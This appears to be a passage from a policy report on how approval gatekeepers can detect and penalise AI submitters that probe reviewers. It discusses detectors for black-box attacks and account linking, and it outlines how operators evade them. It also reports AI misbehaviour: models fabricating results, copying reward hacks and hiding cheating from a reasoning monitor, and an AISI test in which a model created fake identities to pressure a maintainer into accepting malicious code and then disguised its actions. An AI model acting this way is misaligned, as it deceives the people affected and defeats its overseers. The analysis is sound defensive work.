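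arXiv's author cap had no obvious effect on total submissions in its first month. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4.4% more than in September. Monthly submissions first passed 30,000 in March, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, so growth since then has averaged up to 5% a month, and October's rise was about what arXiv could have expected without a cap. But one month is weak evidence, and a cap that affects a small proportion of authors was unlikely to reduce the total much. It would be more useful to know whether moderators now see fewer bad papers.

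NIH set its limit a year earlier. Since September 2025, it has accepted at most six applications per calendar year from each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project. The limit covers new applications, resubmissions, renewals and revisions, and exempts only training and conference grants (NIH, 2025). NIH cited evidence that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round, and said this may unfairly strain the review process. Only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six applications in 2024, before the limit took effect, according to NIH's *Apply Responsibly*.

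The NIH rule is harder to avoid than arXiv's because it also covers investigators who lead a project jointly. Colleagues can't get around it by taking turns submitting unless one of them gives up being named as a leader. Investigators have to keep track of their own totals, according to *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*, a notice that the University of California, San Francisco updated in June 2026. The limit hasn't stopped the overall growth in applications either, and the January 2027 round had a record number.

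### What a cap does to a submitter that learns

A cap slows learning, and it means that each filing used as a probe is one the operator can't use for a product it wants approved. A submitter needs 8 to 11 verdicts to find out which three requirements the example registry's reviewers check. That is about 2% of its filings if it files 500 a year, but between a third and almost half if it is capped at two a month. Under a cap of six a year, the search would run into a second year, and after the first six verdicts the submitter would have at most a 29% chance of naming the right three.

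All of this assumes that the cap applies to the operator rather than to each account. The operator in the example spreads its 500 filings over 300 linked accounts, or fewer than two per account per year, so it could comply with either arXiv's limit or NIH's without changing anything. A cap per account mainly restricts people who file openly under one name.

arXiv is right to count rejected papers toward its limit if the aim is to stop probing, since a prober learns as much from rejections as from approvals. This hurts authors whose papers a moderator rejects by mistake. Avasthi notes that arXiv doesn't count papers withdrawn before it announces them, and worries that authors will withdraw good work to be safe. Such an exemption would also let a prober learn from a filing without it counting toward the limit, because the prober may be able to tell from a long delay or a reviewer's question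 that the filing is likely to be rejected, and then withdraw it. The registry should count a filing from the moment a reviewer opens it.

### Fees, waiting periods and disclosure

A cap is one of several ways to make repeated filing less attractive:

| Measure | What a prober loses | How an operator can get around it | Cost to honest applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on filings | Slots for real filings | Use linked accounts | Several good submissions may be ready at once |
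| Fee for each filing | Money on every probe | Spread the cost over hundreds of later filings | Hardest on those with little money |
| Waiting period after a rejection | Time between attempts | Continue the search with another product | A missing signature can take as long to fix as a new design |
| Disclosure of earlier rejections | The appearance of a first-time applicant | Lie, and risk an audit | Reviewers may hold the rejection against them |

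A flat fee deters frequent submitters less than it seems to, because they reuse what they learn. Suppose that knowing which nine requirements to neglect saves an operator $50 on each of 490 later filings, or $24,500 a year. If finding those requirements takes 8 to 11 extra filings, the search remains profitable until the fee reaches between $2,200 and $3,100. A company with only one product would have to pay the same fee. Charging more for each additional filing may be fairer to that company, but an operator could keep paying the lowest rate by spreading its filings across linked accounts.

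Waiting periods have a similar bias. A small company with one product has to wait, while an operator with hundreds can submit another in the meantime. A registry that still wants a waiting period could allow the first resubmission immediately and require a wait only before later ones, since those mostly help weak submissions.

Disclosure is the most promising of these measures, although it doesn't prevent any filings. The institution could ask on its form whether it or another institution has rejected the same or a similar submission, and what has changed since. An honest applicant can answer in a few minutes. An operator who wants to make a series of probes look unrelated has to make a false statement, which an auditor can find, unlike the probe itself. Disclosure also makes detection easier, because the registry can set aside declared resubmissions and concentrate on undeclared ones.

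To keep an earlier rejection from prejudicing reviewers, the answers should go to the registry's staff, and reviewers should see them only after recording a first verdict.

### Signs of a probing campaign

Every sign of probing has an innocent explanation, and a careful operator can avoid most of them:

| Sign | Honest behaviour that looks similar | What the sign misses |
|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate filings | Revising a submission, or filing for several similar products | Probes spread over different products |
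| One feature changed at a time | Fixing possible faults one by one | Planned experiments that change several features together |
| Movement towards the boundary | Improving a submission until it passes | Submitters who already know roughly where the boundary is |
| Indifference to a particular approval | Dropping a product for lack of money | Operators who use their approvals and also learn from them |
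| Filing soon after each verdict | Using an AI system that works overnight | Random delays |
| Similar sequences across accounts | Hiring the same consultant or laboratory | Accounts that share neither text nor payment details |

When an institution rejects submissions without giving reasons, honest applicants look more like probers, because they may fix one possible fault at a time and resubmit after each fix. But honest applicants keep each fix, while a prober also removes parts that were already good enough, to see whether the reviewer notices.

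The direction of the changes is therefore more informative than their size. In the earlier search for a secret pass mark, the submitter won approval three times and each time filed something weaker next. An honest applicant might file at 52, 61 and 70 and then stop. An honest company might also follow an approved product with a weaker filing, such as one for a cheaper version. If a registry stores the score of each filing, the institution can easily find weaker filings that follow an approval and ask about them.

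It takes longer to see that a submitter doesn't care about approval. A year after approving a submitter's products, the registry could check how many went on sale. It could also count how many times the submitter was rejected for a trivial fault and never fixed it. The registry should ask for an explanation if a submitter has abandoned 40 products, though not if it has abandoned only one.

None of these measures work against an operator who hides probes among real filings. An operator with 500 real products can leave the user manual out of one application and the safety data out of another, while still wanting every application to succeed. Each looks like the work of a slightly careless applicant. The registry has a better chance of detecting what the operator has learned than of detecting the probes. Once the operator knows which three requirements reviewers check, its filings will satisfy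 those three and neglect the other nine.

To look for this, the registry could have a second reviewer check all 12 requirements in a random sample of approved filings. Suppose most applicants meet 95% of the requirements that reviewers usually check and 85% of the others, because reviewers tend to check the important ones. A submitter that meets 99% of the usually checked requirements and 40% of the others has probably learned which ones reviewers check. This test also finds submitters that learned the reviewers' habits from public decisions, without filing any probes.

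### Stateful detection

Computer security researchers have studied a similar problem. An image classifier, a program that labels pictures, can mislabel a picture after changes that people barely notice. An attacker who can't see inside the program can still find such a change by submitting thousands of slightly different pictures and watching the labels. Looking at each picture separately doesn't reliably reveal the attack.

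Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed looking at the sequence instead. Their detector works in four steps:

1. It stores a compact description of each picture an account sends, designed so that pictures that look alike get similar descriptions.
2. It compares each new picture with the 50 most similar earlier ones from the same account.
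3. It raises an alarm if the average difference is below a threshold. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that it would flag only 0.1% of ordinary pictures.
4. The operator of the classifier closes the account, either at once or after a random number of further queries, so that the attacker can't tell what set off the alarm.

Of the two standard attacks they tried, the one that needed fewer queries took about 14,700 to produce one successful picture and set off 288 alarms. They conclude that an attacker would need at least 200 accounts for each picture. They also tried attacks designed to evade the detector, for example by changing each picture's brightness so that it looked new but usually got the same label. The most effective of these still set off 97 alarms.

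Attackers can avoid the alarms by spreading out their queries, but this takes more time or money. If the detector stores each query for 100 hours, the attack that set off 97 alarms would take over a year to run without triggering any. If it instead stores each account's last 10,000 queries, the attacker has to send thousands of harmless queries between the real ones, which raises the price from about $20 to about $1,500 at the commercial rate Chen and colleagues used. Keeping records can likewise make a gatekeeper's modest fee or waiting period more effective against probing.

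This detector examines each account separately and needs about 50 queries before it can raise an alarm. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) addressed both weaknesses by comparing every new picture with recent pictures from all accounts. It reduces each picture to a small set of codes, called a fingerprint, that stays nearly the same when the picture changes slightly. In tests, it detected most attacks within two to six queries. It also rejected the queries it flagged, so attackers who kept trying with new accounts never succeeded, whereas 78–100% of them succeeded against the earlier detector.

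Researchers later designed attacks that evade detectors of this kind. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes a newer detector that one of these attacks can evade only by adding so much noise to the picture that the attack is no longer useful.

Probing is harder to detect at an approval gate than in the image classifiers these detectors protect. Li and colleagues could rely on ordinary users rarely sending nearly identical pictures, but honest applicants send nearly identical applications whenever they revise. A gate also has much less data to work with, because someone probing the registry may need fewer than a dozen queries, while the attacks on image classifiers took thousands. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no detector that monitors queries can catch an attacker who sends none. Such an attacker practises on a similar classifier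 instead, and one targeting an approval gate could practise on a model trained on published decisions.

The registry can still borrow the basic method if it compares filings across all accounts and leaves out declared resubmissions. It should compare facts more than wording, because an AI system can rewrite an application in seconds, much as the attackers changed the brightness of their pictures. Test results, product dimensions and the list of requirements each filing meets are harder to disguise, because the prober has to control those details to learn what led to the verdict.

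A registry can also adapt Blacklight's refusal to answer in a way that is fair to applicants. If someone files nearly the same submission again without saying what has changed, the registry can send back the earlier decision instead of making a new one. The submitter then learns nothing new, and the registry avoids another review. An honest applicant only has to explain what is different to get a new decision.

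### Linking accounts

AI companies face operators who run thousands of accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, to copy abilities of its Claude models through distillation, which means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. According to Anthropic, the three companies collected more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account.

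Individual requests did not reveal the campaigns. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for expert data analysis, which anyone might send. The prompt became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Anthropic linked DeepSeek's accounts through shared payment methods, identical usage patterns and coordinated timing. It attributed Moonshot's campaign by matching request metadata to the public profiles of senior staff.

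The operators also adapted. One access reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic responded with tools that look for coordinated accounts, exchanged technical evidence with other AI companies, and tightened verification for the account types the campaigns had exploited most, such as education and start-up accounts.

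This account comes from a company with a commercial interest in stopping the copying, and it doesn't say how many honest accounts the same methods flagged. The campaigns it describes were also thousands of times larger than an approval gate would see, and the patterns are much fainter with 500 filings a year. But the registry could still use the same types of evidence, by comparing payment details, contact addresses, company directors, laboratories and the hidden data in document files, such as the name of the computer that produced them.

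Shared details often have an ordinary cause. Forty small companies may use the same consultant, who pays their fees from one account and writes every application from one template. The registry can reduce the confusion by asking on the form who prepared the submission and with which AI service. A consultant then has no reason to appear as 40 separate applicants, and an operator who wants to appear that way has to lie on the form.

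Once the registry knows who prepared each filing, it should cap filings per applicant and look for probing across all the filings from each preparer. If the cap applied to preparers instead, a filing service with 300 genuine clients and a limit of 24 filings a year would have to turn away at least 276 of them.

### Most alarms will be false

Suppose 100 of the registry's 10,000 filings are probes, and a test catches 90% of probes but wrongly flags 5% of other filings. The test flags 90 probes and 495 of the 9,900 other filings, so only about 15% of the 585 flagged filings are probes.

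The general formula for the share of flagged filings that are probes is

bd / (bd + (1 − b)f),

where *b* is the share of all filings that are probes, *d* is the share of probes the test catches and *f* is the share of honest filings it flags. When probes are rare, the false alarms matter more than the detection rate. Even a perfect detection rate would raise the share from 15% to only 17%, while fewer false alarms would make a large difference:

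| Honest filings flagged | Probes flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

The table is optimistic because a stricter threshold usually catches fewer probes as well. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attacks such detectors can catch at a given false-alarm rate. Chen and colleagues achieved good results with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, but they worked with photographs, where honest near-duplicates are rare, so the registry should expect to do worse. The registry also doesn't know how many probes there are. If there are only 10, fewer than 2% of the flags at the 5% setting are correct.

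Requiring two signs of probing instead of one makes flags more accurate if the signs are independent. If a second test has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent of the first's, both tests flag 81 probes and about 25 honest filings, so 77% of the flags are correct. But many of the signs occur together. An honest applicant that fixes one fault at a time will produce near-duplicates, change one feature at a time and move towards the boundary, so three matching signs may be little stronger evidence than one.

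When the registry judges a submitter by its whole record, it also has to account for the number of filings. At a 5% false-alarm rate, an honest consultant with 40 filings has an 87% chance of at least one flag. The registry should therefore look for submitters with many more flags than others with the same number of filings.

### Responses that allow for mistakes

If the registry automatically rejected everything it flagged, it would turn away 495 honest filings to stop 90 probes. Auditing all 585 in depth, at 10 hours each, would take 5,850 hours, almost three times its annual budget. The first response to a flag should therefore take little staff time and do little harm to an honest applicant, and only the cases that still look suspicious should go further.

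The mildest response is for the registry to send a less detailed decision letter, one that leaves out the exact score but still gives the reasons. A senior reviewer can then compare the related filings, which the original reviewers couldn't do because each saw only one. This comparison should resolve many false alarms, for example when the reviewer sees that an applicant has kept every repair.

If the series still looks odd, the registry can ask to speak to the person responsible for the submission. Someone who knows the product can explain in ten minutes why the second version had a smaller battery, but someone who has only lent a name to an operator probably can't. The registry shouldn't treat poor English or nervousness as a sign of guilt. It should accept written answers from people who need that option, although these are weaker evidence because they are easier to produce with AI.

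An identity check comes last in this sequence. It establishes whether a real person or company stands behind the account and whether the same one stands behind others. Suppose the senior reviewer clears 90% of the honest filings and mistakenly clears 10% of the probes, and the conversation clears 80% of the remaining honest filings and 20% of the remaining probes. These rates are invented, but they show how the proportions can change:

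| Response | Filings affected | Probes | Honest filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter without an exact score, and a senior reviewer | 585 | 90 | 495 |
| Request for contact | 131 | 81 | 50 |
| Identity check before the next filing | 75 | 65 | 10 |

By the last step, 87% of the cases are probes, up from 15%. The ten honest applicants have to prove who they are, which is a nuisance, but they don't lose their approval. At an hour per filing, the senior reviewer's part would take 585 hours a year, or about four months of one person's time.

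The registry shouldn't try to corrupt suspected probers' records by deliberately sending them wrong verdicts, because at the first step this would mislead more than five honest applicants for every prober.

#### Bugcrowd's thresholds

Bugcrowd, a company that pays outside researchers on behalf of its clients for reporting security flaws, uses graded responses. It says its queues grew by more than 334% in three weeks, not counting legitimate reports from traditional research. According to Bugcrowd, some of the submissions came from security firms that repeatedly sent in reports with little detail from several fake accounts, then used its verdicts to train AI systems on what counts as a valid finding.

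That is probing in the sense used here, and it is the closest thing to a documented case in a real approval process. Bugcrowd doesn't say whether the systems learned to get invalid reports accepted, so it isn't yet a case of successful gaming. The other reports came from beginners who submitted AI agents' work without checking it, and from automated systems that sent many slight variations of one template.

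Bugcrowd's new rules depend on how many invalid reports an account has sent:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| 10 or more invalid reports | The researcher must verify their identity before reporting again |
| 10 or more invalid reports in a row | Bugcrowd reviews the account and may suspend it for 30 days if the cause is unchecked AI output |
| "Submission farming" | A permanent ban, which Bugcrowd will reconsider only after a formal appeal and an identity check |

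The identity check comes early here, which makes sense because anyone can open an account. A patent office or grant funder usually knows who its applicants are, so it would learn less from the same check.

The limit of 10 total invalid reports will eventually catch many honest researchers. Someone whose reports are invalid 30% of the time reaches it after about 33 reports. That is acceptable for a check the researcher has to pass once, but a poor reason for a suspension. The rule about consecutive invalid reports is less likely to catch experienced researchers. If half of a researcher's reports are invalid, the chance that a given ten in a row are all invalid is about 1 in 1,000, while for a beginner with 80% invalid reports it is 11%. Bugcrowd reviews these accounts before suspending anyone and includes guidance with a suspension, which suits beginners.

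Neither threshold is well suited to catching a careful prober. A submitter searching for the boundary chooses filings that are about as likely to succeed as fail, so ten failures in a row are very unlikely. It can also abandon each account after nine invalid reports, so 300 accounts would allow 2,700 invalid reports before anyone has to show identification. Bugcrowd would need to combine its thresholds with evidence that links accounts, as it evidently did when it traced some accounts to security firms.

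An early identity check would make new accounts more expensive, but an operator can pay real people to register on its behalf. The registry can make this harder by occasionally asking the named person about a filing, even if no test has flagged it.

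## Set penalties that reach the operator of an AI submitter

When a person cheats an approval process, the one who lied, the one who profited and the one who pays the fine are usually the same. With an AI submitter they can all be different. The software writes the false claim, an account files it, the operator profits from the approval, and a vendor may have sold the same software to hundreds of other operators. A gatekeeper that has proved gaming first has to decide which of these to penalise:

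| Target | Penalty | Effect on later filings |
|---|---|---|
| The filing | Reject it or cancel its approval | Removes one gain, but the operator can file again and its system keeps the verdict |
| The account | Suspend or ban it | Little, if a new account is cheap |
| The operator | Fine it, keep its deposit or suspend all its accounts | The most, because the operator can change, supervise or switch off the system |
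| The AI product | Refuse filings prepared with it | The vendor must fix the product to keep its customers, but honest users lose it too |
| The memory | Make the operator delete what the system has learned | Removes the advantage itself, unless the operator has kept a copy |

An AI system has no savings, licence or career to lose. A penalty changes its behaviour only if the operator changes the system, or if the system's design or memory makes it respond to the penalty. Relying on the system to respond is unreliable, because a record that the registry banned 40 accounts over shared photographs could lead it either to stop faking photographs or to use a different camera for each account.

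In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete the algorithms it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. The registry could likewise make deleting the submitter's memory a condition for returning after a suspension. But it can't search an operator's computers for copies, so it should also change what its reviewers check.

A gatekeeper can easily end up penalising accounts instead of the operators behind them. Bugcrowd, for example, holds a human researcher responsible for every report, and its terms forbid using its verdicts to train AI systems. But the penalties it announced apply to accounts, and a security firm that loses one keeps everything it learned from past verdicts.

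### Certainty and severity

The economic theory of punishment starts with an essay from 1968, which Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, reprinted. Becker assumes that people break a rule when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time. Two things then discourage them: the probability of punishment, *p*, and its size, *f*. Becker adds up what offences cost society as

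L = D(O) + C(p, O) + bpfO,

where *O* is the number of offences, *D* the net damage they do, *C* the cost of catching offenders and *bpfO* the cost of punishing them. The factor *b* depends on the type of punishment. It is about zero for a fine, because someone else receives the money, and above 1 for prison, which costs the public money on top of what the prisoner loses.

If offenders care only about the average outcome, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and punish those few enormously. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti ruled this out by capping penalties. If offenders like risk, that policy is no longer the cheapest, because they respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity. Becker cites studies of serious crime in US states that usually found this stronger response to certainty.

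Operators can behave the same way without enjoying gambling. If the registry could collect in full, a $50,000 fine with a 2% chance of detection and a $10,000 fine with a 10% chance would each cost an operator $1,000 on average. If the operator files through a company that owns only $5,000, the average cost falls to $100 for the first fine and $500 for the second. Larger fines wouldn't raise these averages because the company has no more money to collect, so only better detection would add deterrence.

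The factor *b* matters too. A suspension keeps an operator's good products off the market along with its bad ones, so the public bears part of the punishment. Fines avoid this, but a journal or a volunteer software project cannot fine anyone and can only keep money the submitter has already deposited.

Becker's theory also suggests that a gatekeeper can reduce gaming more gently by making honest filing quicker and cheaper, because people commit fewer offences when honest work pays better.

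### A ban is worth only the cost of coming back

Suppose a permanent ban would cost an operator $100,000 in future profits. If the operator can return by registering a new company for $500, and the delay costs another $2,000, the ban costs only $2,500. The operator's system also keeps its model of the reviewers when it moves to the new account.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modeled how this affects everyone else. In each round, players are paired at random and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each. A player who cheats a cooperator gets 2 points, and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Everyone can see the record attached to each name. After each round, a share *α* of the players leave and are replaced by newcomers.

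If names are permanent, people can punish anyone who cheated in the last round, and nearly everyone cooperates. But if a new name is free, a cheat can return the next day as a newcomer, so the community has to treat newcomers badly enough that nobody wants to become one again. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying your dues". Newcomers cooperate with established players, who are sometimes allowed to cheat them.

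Under these dues, the average payoff is about

1 − α / (2 − α)

of what full cooperation would bring. If a tenth of the players are replaced each round, the community loses about 5%. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no other stable arrangement does noticeably better. An established player must always expect enough more than a newcomer, or cheating and starting again would pay.

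The five per cent loss falls on newcomers. In the model, they live long enough to recover some of it from the next generation. Someone who applies to the registry only once is always a newcomer, so they bear the loss without recovering any of it.

A gatekeeper can choose what form the dues take:

- **Entry fee.** This needs no judgement about who has misbehaved. But Friedman and Resnick show that if some people value money much more than others, a fee high enough to deter the rich keeps the poor out.
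- **Deposit.** An honest applicant gets it back. Somebody has to decide who forfeits it, which is a problem in an open online community but not at a gate, where the gatekeeper already makes decisions.
- **Probation.** The registry could audit an account's first few filings more often. This is hardest on one-time applicants, whose only filing is always on probation.
- **Identity check.** It makes returning difficult if each person can pass only once, but it ends anonymity.

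For the last problem, Friedman and Resnick propose "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. An intermediary checks who someone is and certifies one pseudonym for them without seeing it, much as a person could sign a letter through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The gatekeeper learns that the applicant has only one such pseudonym, but not who they are. An operator could still pay people to lend it their identifiers, but they should charge more because they can't replace an identifier that gets banned. If the applicants are companies, the intermediary would have to certify the people who control them, since anyone can found another company.

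Operators can use linked accounts to evade most of the earlier defences, but deposits cost them more with each account. If the registry asks for $2,000 per account, an operator with 300 accounts must tie up $600,000. At 5% interest that costs $30,000 a year, while an applicant with one account loses $100. If the registry can prove that the accounts are linked and keeps all the deposits, it collects almost the $615,000 needed to deter one gamed filing worth $10,000 at the current audit rate. If it can't prove the link, it collects only one $2,000 deposit. A small company that can't spare $2,000 for a year would need an alternative, such as an identity check.

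### Existing sanctions and the proof they require

The FDA's Application Integrity Policy is the most fully developed example from an approval process. *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991) sets out the policy. The agency wrote it after finding that four of its employees had taken illegal payments from generic drug companies and that eleven such companies had submitted false data.

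If the FDA has serious doubts about a company's data, it stops the scientific review of the affected applications until it knows whether the data are reliable. It ordinarily refuses or withdraws an application that contains fraudulent data, even if the company offers replacement data. The company has to file a new application that identifies what was false in the old one, and its most senior official must certify that the new one is accurate. Under a similar rule, the operator of an AI submitter couldn't rescue an application by correcting only the false data an auditor found.

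The policy treats anything a company's employees or agents do as the company's own act. The rule was written for consultants and contractors, but it also suits AI submitters because the agency does not have to prove who inside the operation made the false statement.

It also requires fairly little proof. The FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities; Final Policy* (1991) requires a reasonable basis and a pattern or practice of wrongful conduct, but not an intention to deceive. The FDA's *AIP Procedures*, written for its staff, define a pattern as more than one instance and count errors caused by negligence or incompetence. Companies asked the FDA to hold a hearing before pausing their reviews. It refused on the grounds that a pause isn't a penalty, though a company waiting to sell its product may experience it as one.

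Some companies also wanted the pause to cover only the applications in which the FDA had found a problem. The agency replied that after finding fraud in one of a company's applications, it had usually found more in the others. But it kept the option to continue reviewing important new treatments, which limits the harm to patients.

A company gets off the FDA's list by helping the investigation, removing the people involved from any authority over FDA matters, and paying outside experts to look for other false data. The FDA receives the experts' reports at the same time as the company. The company then commits to a plan to prevent more false data, and the agency inspects it again. According to FDA's *Application Integrity Policy List*, Diagnostic Products Corporation spent 18 months on the list and Hill Dermaceuticals spent ten years.

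Hill was also the last company added to the list, in 2011. Five of the 11 companies still listed are out of business. Either the policy deters companies very well or the agency now prefers other methods, but we can't tell which from the list.

One of those other methods is to act against a supplier. FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity* reports that two Chinese testing laboratories copied results from other studies or created false or otherwise invalid data for medical devices. The agency will reject all study data from both laboratories until they fix the problem. Lachman Consultants' *Data Integrity in Device Submissions* (2026) mentions letters to three firms.

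A registry could treat an AI filing service the same way. The service would lose its whole business instead of one account, and its clients would have a reason to check its work, just as the FDA tells device makers to check the work of their laboratories. But this would also hurt clients with genuine data, so the registry should let them refile at once through someone else, without paying a new fee or losing their place in the queue.

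Other regimes require different amounts of proof:

| Sanction | What the institution has to establish | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| FDA pause in reviewing | A reasonable basis and more than one instance, without intent | The company, including for its agents' acts |
| FDA debarment, a ban from certain regulated activities | Typically a criminal conviction | The person or company |
| US federal courts, Rule 11 | That someone filed a document without a reasonable inquiry into its accuracy | The lawyer or party who presented it, and usually the law firm |
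| US patent office, 37 CFR 11.18 | Much the same | Whoever presented the document |
| Apple's App Store | Apple's own finding that a developer tried to trick the review | The developer, who loses the apps and the account |

The FDA still adds names to its debarment lists, including in April and May 2026. Waiting for a conviction protects the innocent, but an AI submitter could file thousands of applications before a trial ended.

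The court and patent rules are the best model for penalizing the people behind an AI submitter. Under them, anyone who presents a document certifies that they have made reasonable inquiries, so the institution can penalize them for not checking without proving they knew of the falsehood. In 2024 the patent office explained that relying on an AI tool's accuracy is not a reasonable inquiry.

Courts have had the most practice with such penalties. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented, objecting mainly that they had stood by the decisions after the court and the other side questioned them. By July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama had concluded that fines and embarrassment weren't deterring lawyers, and disqualified three lawyers from a case and referred the matter to the state bar. A lawyer's licence is hard to replace,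 so it is much closer to a permanent name than an app store account is.

### Whether AI agents respond to stated penalties

*When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether the threat of a ban makes an AI system behave. The study had language models play 50 researchers who wrote and reviewed papers over ten rounds. As authors, they knew the cost of fabricating a result, how likely each reviewer was to notice, and that detection meant a ban. As reviewers, they knew that any dishonest score carried a 1% risk of an audit and a two-round suspension. Some reviewers belonged to alliances of five.

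| Behaviour | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Qwen3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with a fabricated result | 0.2–0.7% | 51–56% |
| Chances taken to mark down a rival's paper, outside an alliance | 12–20% | 11–13% |
| The same, inside an alliance | 75–80% | 30–32% |
| The same, inside an alliance but told to count only their own papers | 39% | 26% |

Both models read the same threat, but Qwen fabricated in more than half its papers and the other model almost never did. Calculation alone does not explain Qwen's behaviour. In an earlier version, simple programs that maximised their acceptances fabricated 3.3% of papers, and reviewers caught three quarters of those. Qwen may have partly misunderstood the game, since in at least half of its decisions it asked for more than its budget or submission limit allowed.

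Li and colleagues never changed the size of the ban, so their results can't show how much it deterred either model, but the two models behaved very differently under the same ban. When a reviewer in an alliance of five marks down a rival, any ally's paper might take the freed place, so the alliance gains five times as much as a lone reviewer would while only one member risks suspension. An operator that risks one account to learn something useful for 300 is in a similar position, so the registry should base the penalty on the operator's gain. But alliance members marked down rivals more often than outsiders did even when they had no reason to care about their allies' papers.

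Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether rejection discourages cheating. Agents received programming problems with a faulty test. They could pass the test only by writing code to produce the wrong answer it required, which their instructions forbade. They could also open a record of their teammates' work, which labelled each piece accepted or rejected.

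When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated too. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who saw a rejected cheat in the record still cheated. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed an acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. Vaid explains that agents copy partly because an acceptance works as permission and partly because the record shows them how to cheat, even when the cheat was rejected.

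Rejection carried no further penalty for these agents, so the experiments don't test fines or bans. In many approval processes, however, rejection is the only penalty. An operator that wants to correct its system should remove a bad filing from the system's memory rather than rely on marking it "rejected". Warnings from other agents worked better than labels, at least when they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if nothing had yet labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% if the record showed an acceptance.

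Models differed here too. When Claude Opus 5.5 could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid notes that in another study an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the task. Still, the operator's choice of model probably matters more than how sternly the registry words its threats. Penalizing operators gives them a reason to choose carefully.

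Penalising the system directly can also backfire. Vaid describes work by Baker and colleagues, who trained a model with a monitor that read its reasoning and penalised signs of cheating. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. A system that learns from bans could learn to hide whatever led to them.

### A model that made its own accounts

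In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute was testing how well AI models could solve hacking exercises. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes how some models went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. It found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

In the most serious case, the model proposed a change containing malicious code to a public software project. It then created several false identities to press a maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the proposal, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

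This happened under unusual conditions. AISI had given the models internet access and turned off some safeguards, and a mistake in the instructions made some runs look impossible to solve in the intended way. AISI doesn't know how far the model believed the people were real, but nobody told it to deceive anyone.

The technology site tbreak reports that GitHub, which hosts the project, disabled the fake accounts. That was necessary, but it gave the model no reason to behave differently, since it could open more. One agent had also left public instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Accounts can therefore outlast the agent that made them, and it would make little sense to ban a later agent for accounts it inherited.

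AISI was able to stop every run within an hour of its security alert, and it is now restricting internet access and adding live monitoring. But the maintainer could not have known that the strangers arguing for the change were a single agent run by a government institute. GitHub's terms require a human to take responsibility for each automated account, but an agent that opens its own accounts skips that step. A gatekeeper should confirm that a person is responsible for an account before it can file, or at least before its views count in anyone's favour.

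### Proportion

Every sanction will sometimes hit an innocent applicant. Let *H* be the harm that a correct ban prevents, *W* the harm that a wrongful one does, and *P* the probability that the applicant is guilty. A ban does more good than harm if

P > W / (H + W).

If a wrongful ban does nine times as much harm as a correct one prevents, the registry should be at least 90% sure that an applicant is guilty before banning it. If a wrongful short pause does half as much harm as a correct one prevents, 33% is enough. In the earlier example of tests for probing, 87% of the cases that reached an identity check were real probes. That is enough to justify the check and a pause, but not a ban that would end ten honest businesses.

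The FDA roughly follows this pattern, requiring a reasonable basis for a pause and usually a conviction for debarment. A registry should also assign appeals to someone who wasn't involved in the original decision, and set an end date for any suspension based on less than clear proof.

#### Operators who didn't know

A system can drift into gaming without its operator knowing, much as Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent drifted into granting refunds. But if ignorance were a complete defence, operators would have an incentive not to check for gaming.

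The registry can decide separately whether to cancel an approval and whether to punish the operator. It should cancel any approval obtained through a false claim, even if the operator didn't know the claim was false, because the product hasn't passed the test. Whether it also keeps the deposit or suspends the operator should depend on how carefully the operator supervised its system, including whether a person read the filing before signing it and whether the operator kept logs and checked a sample of filings against the facts. A one-person business with one application shouldn't need the same checks as a service that files 500.

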